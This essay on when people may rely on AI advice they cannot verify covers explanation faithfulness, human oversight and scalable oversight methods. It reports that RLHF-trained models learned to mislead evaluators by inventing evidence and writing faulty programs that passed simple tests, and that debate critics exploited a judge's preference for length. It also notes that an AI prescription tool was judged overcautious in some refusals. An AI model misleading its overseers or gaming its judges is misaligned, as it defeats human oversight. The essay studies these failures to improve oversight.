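The official can test for such an influence without knowing any economics. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges an explanation by whether it predicts what a model does when someone edits the prompt. In one example, a model gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The explanation was that the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses.

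The official could delete the sentence about the mayor and run the request another 30 times. If 26 of the original 30 plans centred on wage subsidies but only nine of the new ones do, the sentence had a large effect. When Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation, studying one behaviour with 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1–2.

They warn that the explanations from these investigations are often compelling but many are probably partly wrong, so they rely on the measured effect of each edit. They also gave an AI three tools for reading a model's internal state, and none helped it predict the effect of an edit better than reading the conversation alone.

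*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a more technical test, in which researchers replace the model's internal state at one written step with its state from a version where that step has different content, then check whether the final answer changes to match. The stronger of the two models tested did better. As the tasks got harder, the weaker model's written steps had less effect on its answers.

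These tests show what caused an answer but not whether it is right. If the model truthfully reports that it chose wage subsidies because of three studies from Denmark, the official still has to decide whether Danish results apply to the city.

### How training can make wrong answers more convincing

Developers often improve a model by training it to give answers that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects people's ability to spot mistakes. They had small models answer questions about long passages, arguing for each answer, and write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

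| Task and source of ratings | Rise in answers that evaluators approved | Rise in wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Questions, with general ratings from chatbot users | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Programming, with two simple tests in place of ratings | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely rose, so the models had mainly become more persuasive. After training, they picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

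The models were tiny by current standards, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. But the effect arose without anyone telling the models to mislead, because what looked right to a hurried person was not always right. The evaluators could at least look up the passage or run the program. Someone rating a ten-year employment plan can judge little more than how sensible it sounds, so the gap between looking right and being right is probably larger there.

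### Breaking the advice into steps

One response is to divide the advice into parts small enough for people to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a training method called iterated amplification, which uses the same idea by combining answers to easier subquestions. The official could apply it to the employment plan as follows:

1. The model splits the plan into smaller questions. How many people under 25 are out of work? How many firms joined similar schemes elsewhere? How many of the subsidised jobs would have existed anyway?
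2. The official sends each question to someone who can check the answer, such as a statistician, an economist or the budget office.
3. If a question is still too hard to check, the model splits it again.
4. The official checks that the plan follows from the answers.

This makes each check easier, as the ledger entry did for the accounts clerk. Research that Young summarises supports parts of the idea. Lightman and colleagues found that, in mathematics, supervising each step of a model's reasoning works better than supervising only the final result. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that splitting a question into subquestions made models' reasoning more faithful. Another method turns a question into a computer program and runs it, so the program itself produces the answer, but many open-ended questions can't be written that way.

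None of these results comes from policy or research planning, where small errors may add up. If a plan depends on 20 independent steps and each has a 95% chance of being right after checking, the chance that all 20 are right is 36% (0.95²⁰).

People can also overlook a step that isn't on the list. Every answer might be correct even though the list leaves out whether firms will replace workers of 26 with subsidised workers of 24. Other questions, such as how much the city should favour young workers over older ones, can't be split into facts.

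### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A person may also find advice easier to check if a developer has trained the model to make its work clear. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions (the prover) and a weaker model judges them (the verifier). The game usually works like this:

1. The verifier learns from solutions that researchers have already marked right or wrong.
2. The prover sometimes plays a helpful role, earning a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
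3. At other times it plays a sneaky role, earning a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

As the verifier becomes harder to fool, the helpful prover should learn to write solutions that a weaker reader can follow. But the prover may solve fewer problems because its solutions have to be clear as well as correct. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

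*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains one model to translate another model's solutions into a form that is easy to check. The model that solves the problems does not change during training. In experiments on school-level mathematics, the solutions became more readable without losing accuracy. The researchers judged readability informally and have not yet measured whether people catch more mistakes.

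This method is hard to apply to the employment plan because its first step needs plans that somebody has already marked right or wrong. A translator could make the plan's reasoning much clearer, which would help an economist find an error in it, but a faithful translation would not make a bad plan better.

### Having two models argue

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. A judge who can't find a flaw alone may still recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

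Someone using a chatbot usually hears from only one model, which defends a single answer. Researchers call this setup consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Human consultants caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

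In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with consultancy, using pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. Each judge chose a statement, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to 100 words per round, and chose again. In the consultancy version, one copy defended one statement and answered the judge's questions.

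| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people with weighted votes | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% (could be chance) |

People clearly gained from debate, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. They started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues had about half of the judges begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Some judges also answered a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

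Debate can also be part of a model's training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model at Google DeepMind to act both as a solver, which answered a mathematics problem, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, read both texts and voted eight times on whether the solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

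Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate with the critic closed a little under half of the gap.

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer texts and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but accept that short critiques leave less room for nuance. They think that in most debate training, a model will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in a similar way.

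Debate may also work less well as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

In both experiments described here, the researchers knew the right answer. If two models debate wage subsidies against apprenticeships, the official will learn which case sounded better but not whether it was right. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same third option. The debate could still raise an objection that the official can check, such as that a subsidy scheme failed in a neighbouring city.

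### Whether to defer to AI on such tasks

People disagree about whether it is ever reasonable to rely on AI for work they can't check themselves. The sharpest arguments are about AI safety research, but they also apply to the city official.

Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that clients can't correct mistakes they don't notice. Choosing an expert takes some expertise, so a company whose managers have poor taste can't tell which designers are good. A better screen design helps only if its designer already knows which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth recommends that clients learn more about the subject, and he thinks even partial knowledge is usually useful.

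The reply mentioned earlier argues that if understanding an idea were not mostly easier than inventing it, people who solved a hard problem could hardly ever convince anyone else, and the exchange of ideas would not work at all. The reply still accepts much of Wentworth's worry. A developer might train an AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible, but nobody could test whether this training carried over to the real task. A reckless organisation might also ask its AI for advice and get a reckless plan back. The reply recommends moving one step at a time and spending a long time considering each proposal.

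Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by an AI safety research group, argues that people will find it increasingly impractical to avoid deferring to AI as it becomes more capable. It suggests building trust on tasks that resemble the real one but have answers people can check:

- Researchers choose a field that people have already explored, such as string theory, keep its findings out of the model's training data, and see whether the model makes sensible progress.
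- They ask the model to reproduce or improve on research that nobody has published.
- They ask for forecasts from a model that has had no direct training in forecasting, and score them against data they have held back from it.
- They deliberately weaken the supervision during training and measure how much worse the model does on tasks that are harder to check. If it does almost as well, they have some reason to expect good work on tasks that nobody can supervise.

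Redwood Research concedes that checking isn't always easier than doing. In philosophy and similar work, extra effort may not produce a reliable answer to compare with the model's. Reviewing a project that would take people several years could take many months or years. Redwood's post also assumes that the model isn't deliberately deceiving its testers, and Redwood doesn't expect the tests to give high assurance.

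The two sides therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest. They mainly disagree about whether good performance on tasks people can check predicts good performance on tasks they can't.

Good results on tests that people can score may not carry over to advice that nobody present can check. AI has so far done better on verifiable work than on open-ended work, so those tests probably overstate how good its other advice is. The available tests are also unrepresentative. The official could collect 40 past employment programmes that were absent from the model's training data and see whether the model picks out the ones that worked. But most programmes with known results are short schemes, judged by how many people had jobs a year later, so success on them would be weak evidence that the model can predict a subsidy's effects over ten years.

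On the other hand, cities already choose human advisers in much the same way, based on their work elsewhere. Redwood Research proposes that an AI match the best human experts, which is a reasonable standard because people also disagree and make mistakes on these questions. The official also has to act, and a plan from the city's own staff would have no track record either.

The advice to move one step at a time may be the most useful part for the official. The city could offer the subsidy in two districts for a year and compare hiring there with hiring in two similar districts. This would answer part of the question, and both economists and non-economists could check the result. It would not show the effects over ten years, or whether firms across the whole city would respond the same way.

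## Setting the required explanation: criteria and worked cases

Five levels of explanation cover cases ranging from a city employment plan, which can be tried in two districts before the city commits to it, to software that suggests a bed for a patient, where a ward can't run a trial every time. Six conditions help to choose a level. The levels and conditions are a synthesis of the law and experiments described so far. No court or regulator has adopted them, and others could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

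### Five levels of explanation

Suppose software suggests an apixaban dose for an 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg and has no recent creatinine result on record.

| Level | What comes with the advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare output | Nothing | "2.5 mg twice a day." |
| 2. Scope and accuracy | The patients in the tests and how often the software was wrong | "Tested on 3,000 adults aged 18 to 90. Wrong dose for 1%." |
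| 3. Basis for this case | The inputs, the evidence and any missing data | "Age 82, weight 58 kg, creatinine missing. Source: prescribing information." |
| 4. Checkable argument | Steps that the person who acts can confirm | "The dose halves if two of three conditions hold. Her age and weight already meet two, so the missing result can't change the dose." |
| 5. Independent judgement | Somebody decides without relying on the advice | A pharmacist works out the dose before seeing the software's answer. |

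Each of levels 2 to 4 adds to the level before it. Advice at levels 1 and 2 is opaque. A level 4 argument doesn't have to be faithful to how the software reached the dose, because the pharmacist can confirm each step.

An explanation only counts if the person acting on the advice can use it. For a patient who can't tell whether the apixaban rule is right, the level 4 argument is hardly better than the dose alone.

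Level 5 needs more than a person who approves what is on the screen. Simply adding a person to a decision doesn't ensure a better outcome, according to the *TechDispatch on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

### When opaque advice is acceptable

A person may act on opaque advice if all six of these conditions hold.

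| Condition | Where it comes from | Level required if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The task is closed and somebody measures the outcomes | London's argument for track records | 4 if the person can check the steps, otherwise 5 |
| The case lies within the track record, and an alarm warns when it doesn't | The failures of Epic's sepsis tool in new hospitals | 5 for a new case, 3 if only the alarm is missing |
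| Someone competent holds the evidence and monitors the results | The learned intermediary doctrine | 2 for the person who acts, or 5 if they can't use it |
| The person who acts can refuse, or the loss is small or reversible | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and the formula for when checking pays | 5, from somebody who can refuse |
| The person affected knows what is material | *Canterbury* and *Montgomery*, and *Estrada* for new treatments | 2, in plain words for that person |
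| Nobody needs the reasons to contest the decision | Vredenburgh's right to an explanation and the EU ruling on the refused phone contract | 3, or 4 if the decision rests on a judgement |

If several conditions fail, the highest level applies. If all six hold, the person who acts may need only the output, because whoever monitors the tool already knows its scope and accuracy. Most developers should give level 2 anyway, since it takes them almost no effort.

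An organisation can easily meet the condition about refusing on paper but fail it in practice. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers that use software to score job applicants. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers thought the software only supported their decisions, but managers concentrated on high scorers and often rejected low scorers after a glance or without looking at all. The condition can therefore hold for the successful applicants and fail for everyone else in the same hiring round.

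*Automated decision-making*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the ICO's draft guidance, gives a useful minimum. The person must review the decision while it can still be changed, have the power to change it, and know enough about the system's limits and risks to judge it.

### Lowering the level as the record grows

A regulator can start at a high level and relax it as evidence builds up. Utah plans to do this with Doctronic, the platform that renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the pilot into three phases:

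1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Under the agreement, the software also compares the patient's photograph of the pill bottle or label with prescription records from Surescripts, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor too.

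Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, which a second doctor usually thought unnecessary. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. These doctors work for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

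The phases are sensible, but they count patients across all drugs, when the safety record for each drug is what matters. If 250 patients were spread evenly over 190 drugs, each drug would have about 1.3 patients. Even 1,250 patients would give fewer than seven per drug. Utah's list includes both cetirizine, an allergy tablet, and apixaban, a blood thinner, and a clean record on the first is almost no evidence about the second. A better rule would move each group of similar drugs to the next phase separately, so that blood thinners stay under full review until about 300 blood thinner renewals have gone without a serious error.

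Doctronic also lacks some information that a family doctor would have. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's health record. Without the record, the AI relies on prescription data and the patient's account. A patient may remember having a kidney test but not the result, so a renewal of apixaban needs at least level 3, and the pharmacist needs to see clearly that the result is missing.

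### How to read the numbers in the four cases

The calculations use the earlier formula for checking, with the same p, L, c and d. The expected loss is p × L without a check and c + p × (1 − d) × L with one.

Losses include harm to health, converted to pounds. The figures are assumptions unless the text gives a source. They are most useful for finding how far an assumption would have to change before a different level became best.

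### Case A: a mammogram score

Case A can meet all six conditions. The task is closed, and the screening programme later counts the missed cancers. The woman is like those in the Swedish trial, and her clinic uses the same equipment. The programme monitors the results, the radiologist can disregard the score, and the woman has read a notice that reports the trial's findings. She does not need the software's reasons to contest a needless recall. So the radiologist may use the risk score without knowing how the software calculated it.

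Reading a written explanation of a score for 30 seconds costs about £1. In the trial's AI group, doctors diagnosed cancer between screenings in 82 of 53,043 women, so p for radiologist and software together is about 0.15%. If each of these cancers costs £40,000, the expected loss is about £62 per woman, and adding the explanation is worthwhile only if it helps radiologists catch more than 1.6% of these cancers.

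That is a low threshold, but an explanation might not reach it. Some of the cancers were not visible at screening, and the software's explanation cannot point out a cancer that the software overlooked. If explanations helped radiologists catch only 1% of the overlooked cancers, the expected loss would rise slightly, from £61.84 to £62.22. In a programme of this size, radiologists would also spend about 440 hours reading the explanations. The programme should test such explanations before requiring them.

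The required level of explanation changes if the tests included no women with breast implants. Suppose the programme screens 2,000 women with implants a year and 14 of them have cancer, about the same rate as in the trial.

| Method | Share of cancers missed | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no AI | 26% (as in the trial) | 3.7 |
| AI-supported, if the trial's result carries over | 19.5% (as in the trial) | 2.7 |
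| AI-supported, if it doesn't | 50% (assumed) | 7.0 |

The assumed 50% is plausible. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8% when the suggested rating was wrong.

Using the software would prevent about one missed cancer if the result carries over, and would add more than three if it doesn't. To justify using it, the programme would have to be at least 78% sure that the result carries over, and nobody has the evidence for that. Level 5 therefore applies, so two radiologists read these women's mammograms without AI, as before, while the software runs in the background and nobody acts on its scores.

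At 14 cancers a year, one programme would need about two decades to collect 300. Several programmes could get an answer within months by pooling stored mammograms from women whose outcomes they already know.

### Case B: a plan for a rare combination of diseases

The specialist's case does not meet the first two conditions, because the task is open in practice and the developer's tests included about two patients with this combination.

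Suppose that the plan has a 20% chance of containing a serious fault and that such a fault costs £30,000.

| What the specialist does | Cost | Faults caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the bare plan | £0 | 0% | £6,000 |
| Reviews the bare plan without help | £300 | 50% | £3,300 |
| Checks a step-by-step argument for the plan | £150 | 70% | £1,950 |
| Writes a plan first, compares the two and consults a colleague | £600 | 85% | £1,500 |

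The independent plan is the best choice even though it costs the most. The argument would be better if p were below 10%, because the extra £450 would then prevent less than £450 of harm. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30 similar patients without a serious fault to show that p is below 10%, but it has only two such patients.

Some parts of the plan need only level 4, because a pharmacist can confirm from a reference that two of the drugs are safe together, and the specialist can check a dose against a published rule. The patient should choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one.

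Writing the plan before seeing the software's plan matters most in unusual cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Some people also saw the AI's two most likely answers, which helped them a great deal on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly but made no clear difference on the 76 it had got wrong. A good model would also have low confidence about a rare combination of diseases.

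### Case C: a patient asks about two medicines

The patient's question is closed because reference books list the interaction, but it fails other conditions. Nobody competent is monitoring the chatbot's answers for this patient, and a dangerous fall in blood pressure is not a small loss.

Published error rates are a poor guide to p because they vary so much and mostly concern old models. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, AI tools got 83–86% of 240 hospital-pharmacy exam questions right. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* includes a study in which ChatGPT answered only 50% of drug enquiries correctly.

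The kind of question also matters. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, ChatGPT was fully correct on general product information, but all three chatbots did badly on children's medicines and herbal products. The researchers asked only four questions of each kind, so the differences are uncertain.

Suppose that a current chatbot misses 10% of dangerous pairs and never gives a false warning, and that one in ten pairs that people ask about is dangerous. In 1,000 questions, it will answer "safe" 910 times and be wrong 10 times, so p is 1.1%. If a wrong answer costs £5,000 on average, the figures are:

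| Who reads the answer | What comes with it | Cost of checking | Wrong answers caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Nothing | £0 | 0% | £55 |
| Patient | A paragraph of reasons | £0.50 | 5% | £53 |
| Patient, who then phones a pharmacist | The exact question to ask | £4 | 95% | £7 |
| Pharmacist, before the patient | Nothing | £2 | 95% | £5 |
| Pharmacist, before the patient | The ingredients checked and a link to the reference entry | £0.50 | 98% | £2 |

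The paragraph of reasons does almost nothing for the patient, so level 5 applies, and the call to the pharmacist provides it.

When a pharmacist reads the answer first, the required level falls to 3, because the list of ingredients and the link make the search faster. If the pharmacist has to approve hundreds of answers a day, the assumed 98% is probably much too high.

### Case D: a plan for the city

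The official's case meets only the condition about refusing. The task is open, no city has tried the plan, and no competent person has evidence about it. Firms and workers who lose out will want reasons they can dispute. The case needs a level 5 explanation and a published level 4 argument for the people affected.

Suppose the wage subsidies cost £20 million, all of it wasted if the plan fails, and the plan has a 50% chance of failing. Adopting it unchecked has an expected loss of £10 million. If a panel of economists reviewed the model's argument for £60,000 and caught 20% of bad plans, the expected loss would fall to about £8.1 million. A one-year trial in two districts that cost £500,000 and exposed 60% of bad plans would reduce it to £4.5 million. Both totals include the cost of the check.

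Nobody knows the real chance of failure, but the choice between the trial and the review doesn't depend much on it. With the same catch rates, the trial is better whenever the chance of failure is above 5.5%. If the chance is 50%, the trial only has to expose about five more bad plans in every 100 than the economists do to be the better choice. The trial counts as an independent judgement because hiring in the two districts doesn't depend on whether the model's reasons were persuasive.

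The trial could also lead the city to drop a plan that would have worked over ten years. The formula leaves out that loss, so the trial's advantage is smaller than calculated.

### Testing the chosen level before use

The values of d in these examples are guesses, and an organisation can replace them with measurements. The test resembles the experiments on clinicians:

1. Collect past cases of the kind that staff will see, with known answers.
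2. Replace some of the right recommendations with wrong ones, preferably mistakes that the model has really made.
3. Give half of the staff the advice at the chosen level and the other half the advice one level lower.
4. For each group, measure Rc and Rw, the shares of correct decisions after right and after wrong advice.
5. Keep the higher level if it raises Rw by enough to justify its cost and doesn't lower Rc much.

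A test that measures only Rw would reward people for rejecting everything. For the same reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends that exams on AI use score people on leaving correct output alone as well as on catching errors.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of Rw. If staff correctly reject 28 of 40 planted errors, Rw is 70%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 84%. With 400 planted errors and the same rejection rate, the range narrows to about 65–75%. Twenty nurses who each see 20 planted errors would be enough, although the range is somewhat wider if some nurses are much better at rejecting errors than others.

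Airports have planted errors in live work for years. As security officers screen bags, software adds an image of a fictional gun, knife or bomb to 1–4% of the X-rays. The officer learns at once whether the threat was fictional. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who spotted more of the fictional threats also caught more of the real forbidden items that testers tried to smuggle past them.

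Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per officer give a reasonably reliable score if officers miss at least a tenth of them. A manager can't tell who is good at the task from planted errors that everyone catches. Before a manager uses a score against one person, it should be more reliable, which would take about 170 images by the standard formula.

The same method would be slow for an individual clinician. A doctor who sees 20 recommendations a day, 2% of them planted errors, would need 250 working days to see 100 planted errors, so a clinic should usually score the team as a whole. The software must also remove each planted error before it can reach a patient.

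### Signs that the level is too low

Three measurements show whether the chosen level is failing in use.

The most direct sign is that staff accept wrong advice about as often as right advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, but these overrides introduced more than twice as many mistakes as they corrected. An organisation that counted only overrides would have concluded that people were checking carefully.

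An override rate near zero is also a warning sign. The ICO suggested that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). A low rate is fine if the advice is almost always right, so managers need to compare the override rate with the tool's error rate. Suppose an audit finds mistakes in 3% of a tool's recommendations and staff override 0.2%. Even if every override corrected a mistake, staff caught only about 7% of them.

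The remaining sign is drifting accuracy. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate, and recommends reviewing oversight whenever the system changes. A clinic can use a monthly error count as a trigger. If a tool is normally wrong 2% of the time and a pharmacist audits 100 recommendations a month, six or more errors would occur by chance in only about one month in 60.

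A trigger like this is slow to detect moderate drift. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the clinic would reach six errors in only about one month in five. A clinic that needs to detect such drift sooner has to audit more recommendations.

### The cost of the levels

Organisations, especially small ones, may object that all this costs too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways to test whether human oversight works. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can complete one even if its staff catch no errors. Experiments measure what staff catch, but they need specialists and may have to be repeated after an update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result.

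The six conditions can serve as the checklist, and a manager could work through them for one kind of recommendation in an afternoon. The developer can run the experiment once and share the results with all similar clinics, so a small clinic only has to check that it resembles the test site.

A higher level isn't always the safer choice. If a nurse spends a minute reading an explanation for each of 200 routine recommendations a day, patients lose more than three hours of the nurse's time. A tool that needs level 5 for almost everything saves no work. According to the EDPS checklist, organisations should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

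### People with no expert to ask

The levels could also deny useful advice to people who have no pharmacist or doctor nearby. Doctronic points out in its proposal to Utah that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that cost keeps people from renewing their prescriptions.

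This objection is right when people would otherwise get no advice. Suppose that, without the chatbot, everyone asking the 1,000 questions in case C would take both medicines. All 100 people with a dangerous pair would be at risk, and the total loss would be £500,000. With the chatbot, only 10 would be at risk, and the loss would be £50,000. For these people, a chatbot that refuses to answer does far more harm than one that is sometimes wrong.

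The result reverses if people would otherwise have read the leaflet in the box and found the warning there. So studies of such tools should compare them with what users really do without them, as the UK experiment on medical chatbots did.

For someone with no expert to ask, level 5 can mean a second source instead of a second person. The chatbot can give its answer, point to the section of the leaflet that lists interactions, and recommend waiting for a pharmacist if that is safe. If waiting is dangerous, as it may be for someone who has run out of a heart medicine, the chatbot should also explain which symptoms need emergency care.

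### Who decides that a task is closed

Developers who want to sell a product and managers who want to save staff time both have a reason to call the task closed. The employers in the ICO's study may have sincerely believed that their tools only supported decisions, but that belief spared them the legal duties that come with automated decisions. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals in which 37% had fully automated rejections.

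Utah has a state office oversee the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says the state has no interest in any company's financial outcome. That removes one conflict of interest, but an office that created a pilot may still want it to succeed. The state's Medical Licensing Board, which called for the pilot's suspension, complained that it had not heard about the pilot until after its launch. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

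The people who grade a task should therefore include someone who gains nothing if it counts as closed and someone who would have to deal with the mistakes. For prescription renewals, a pharmacist from outside the company could fill both roles. If the graders often disagree when they mark the same answers separately, the task is open, even if the developer calls it closed.
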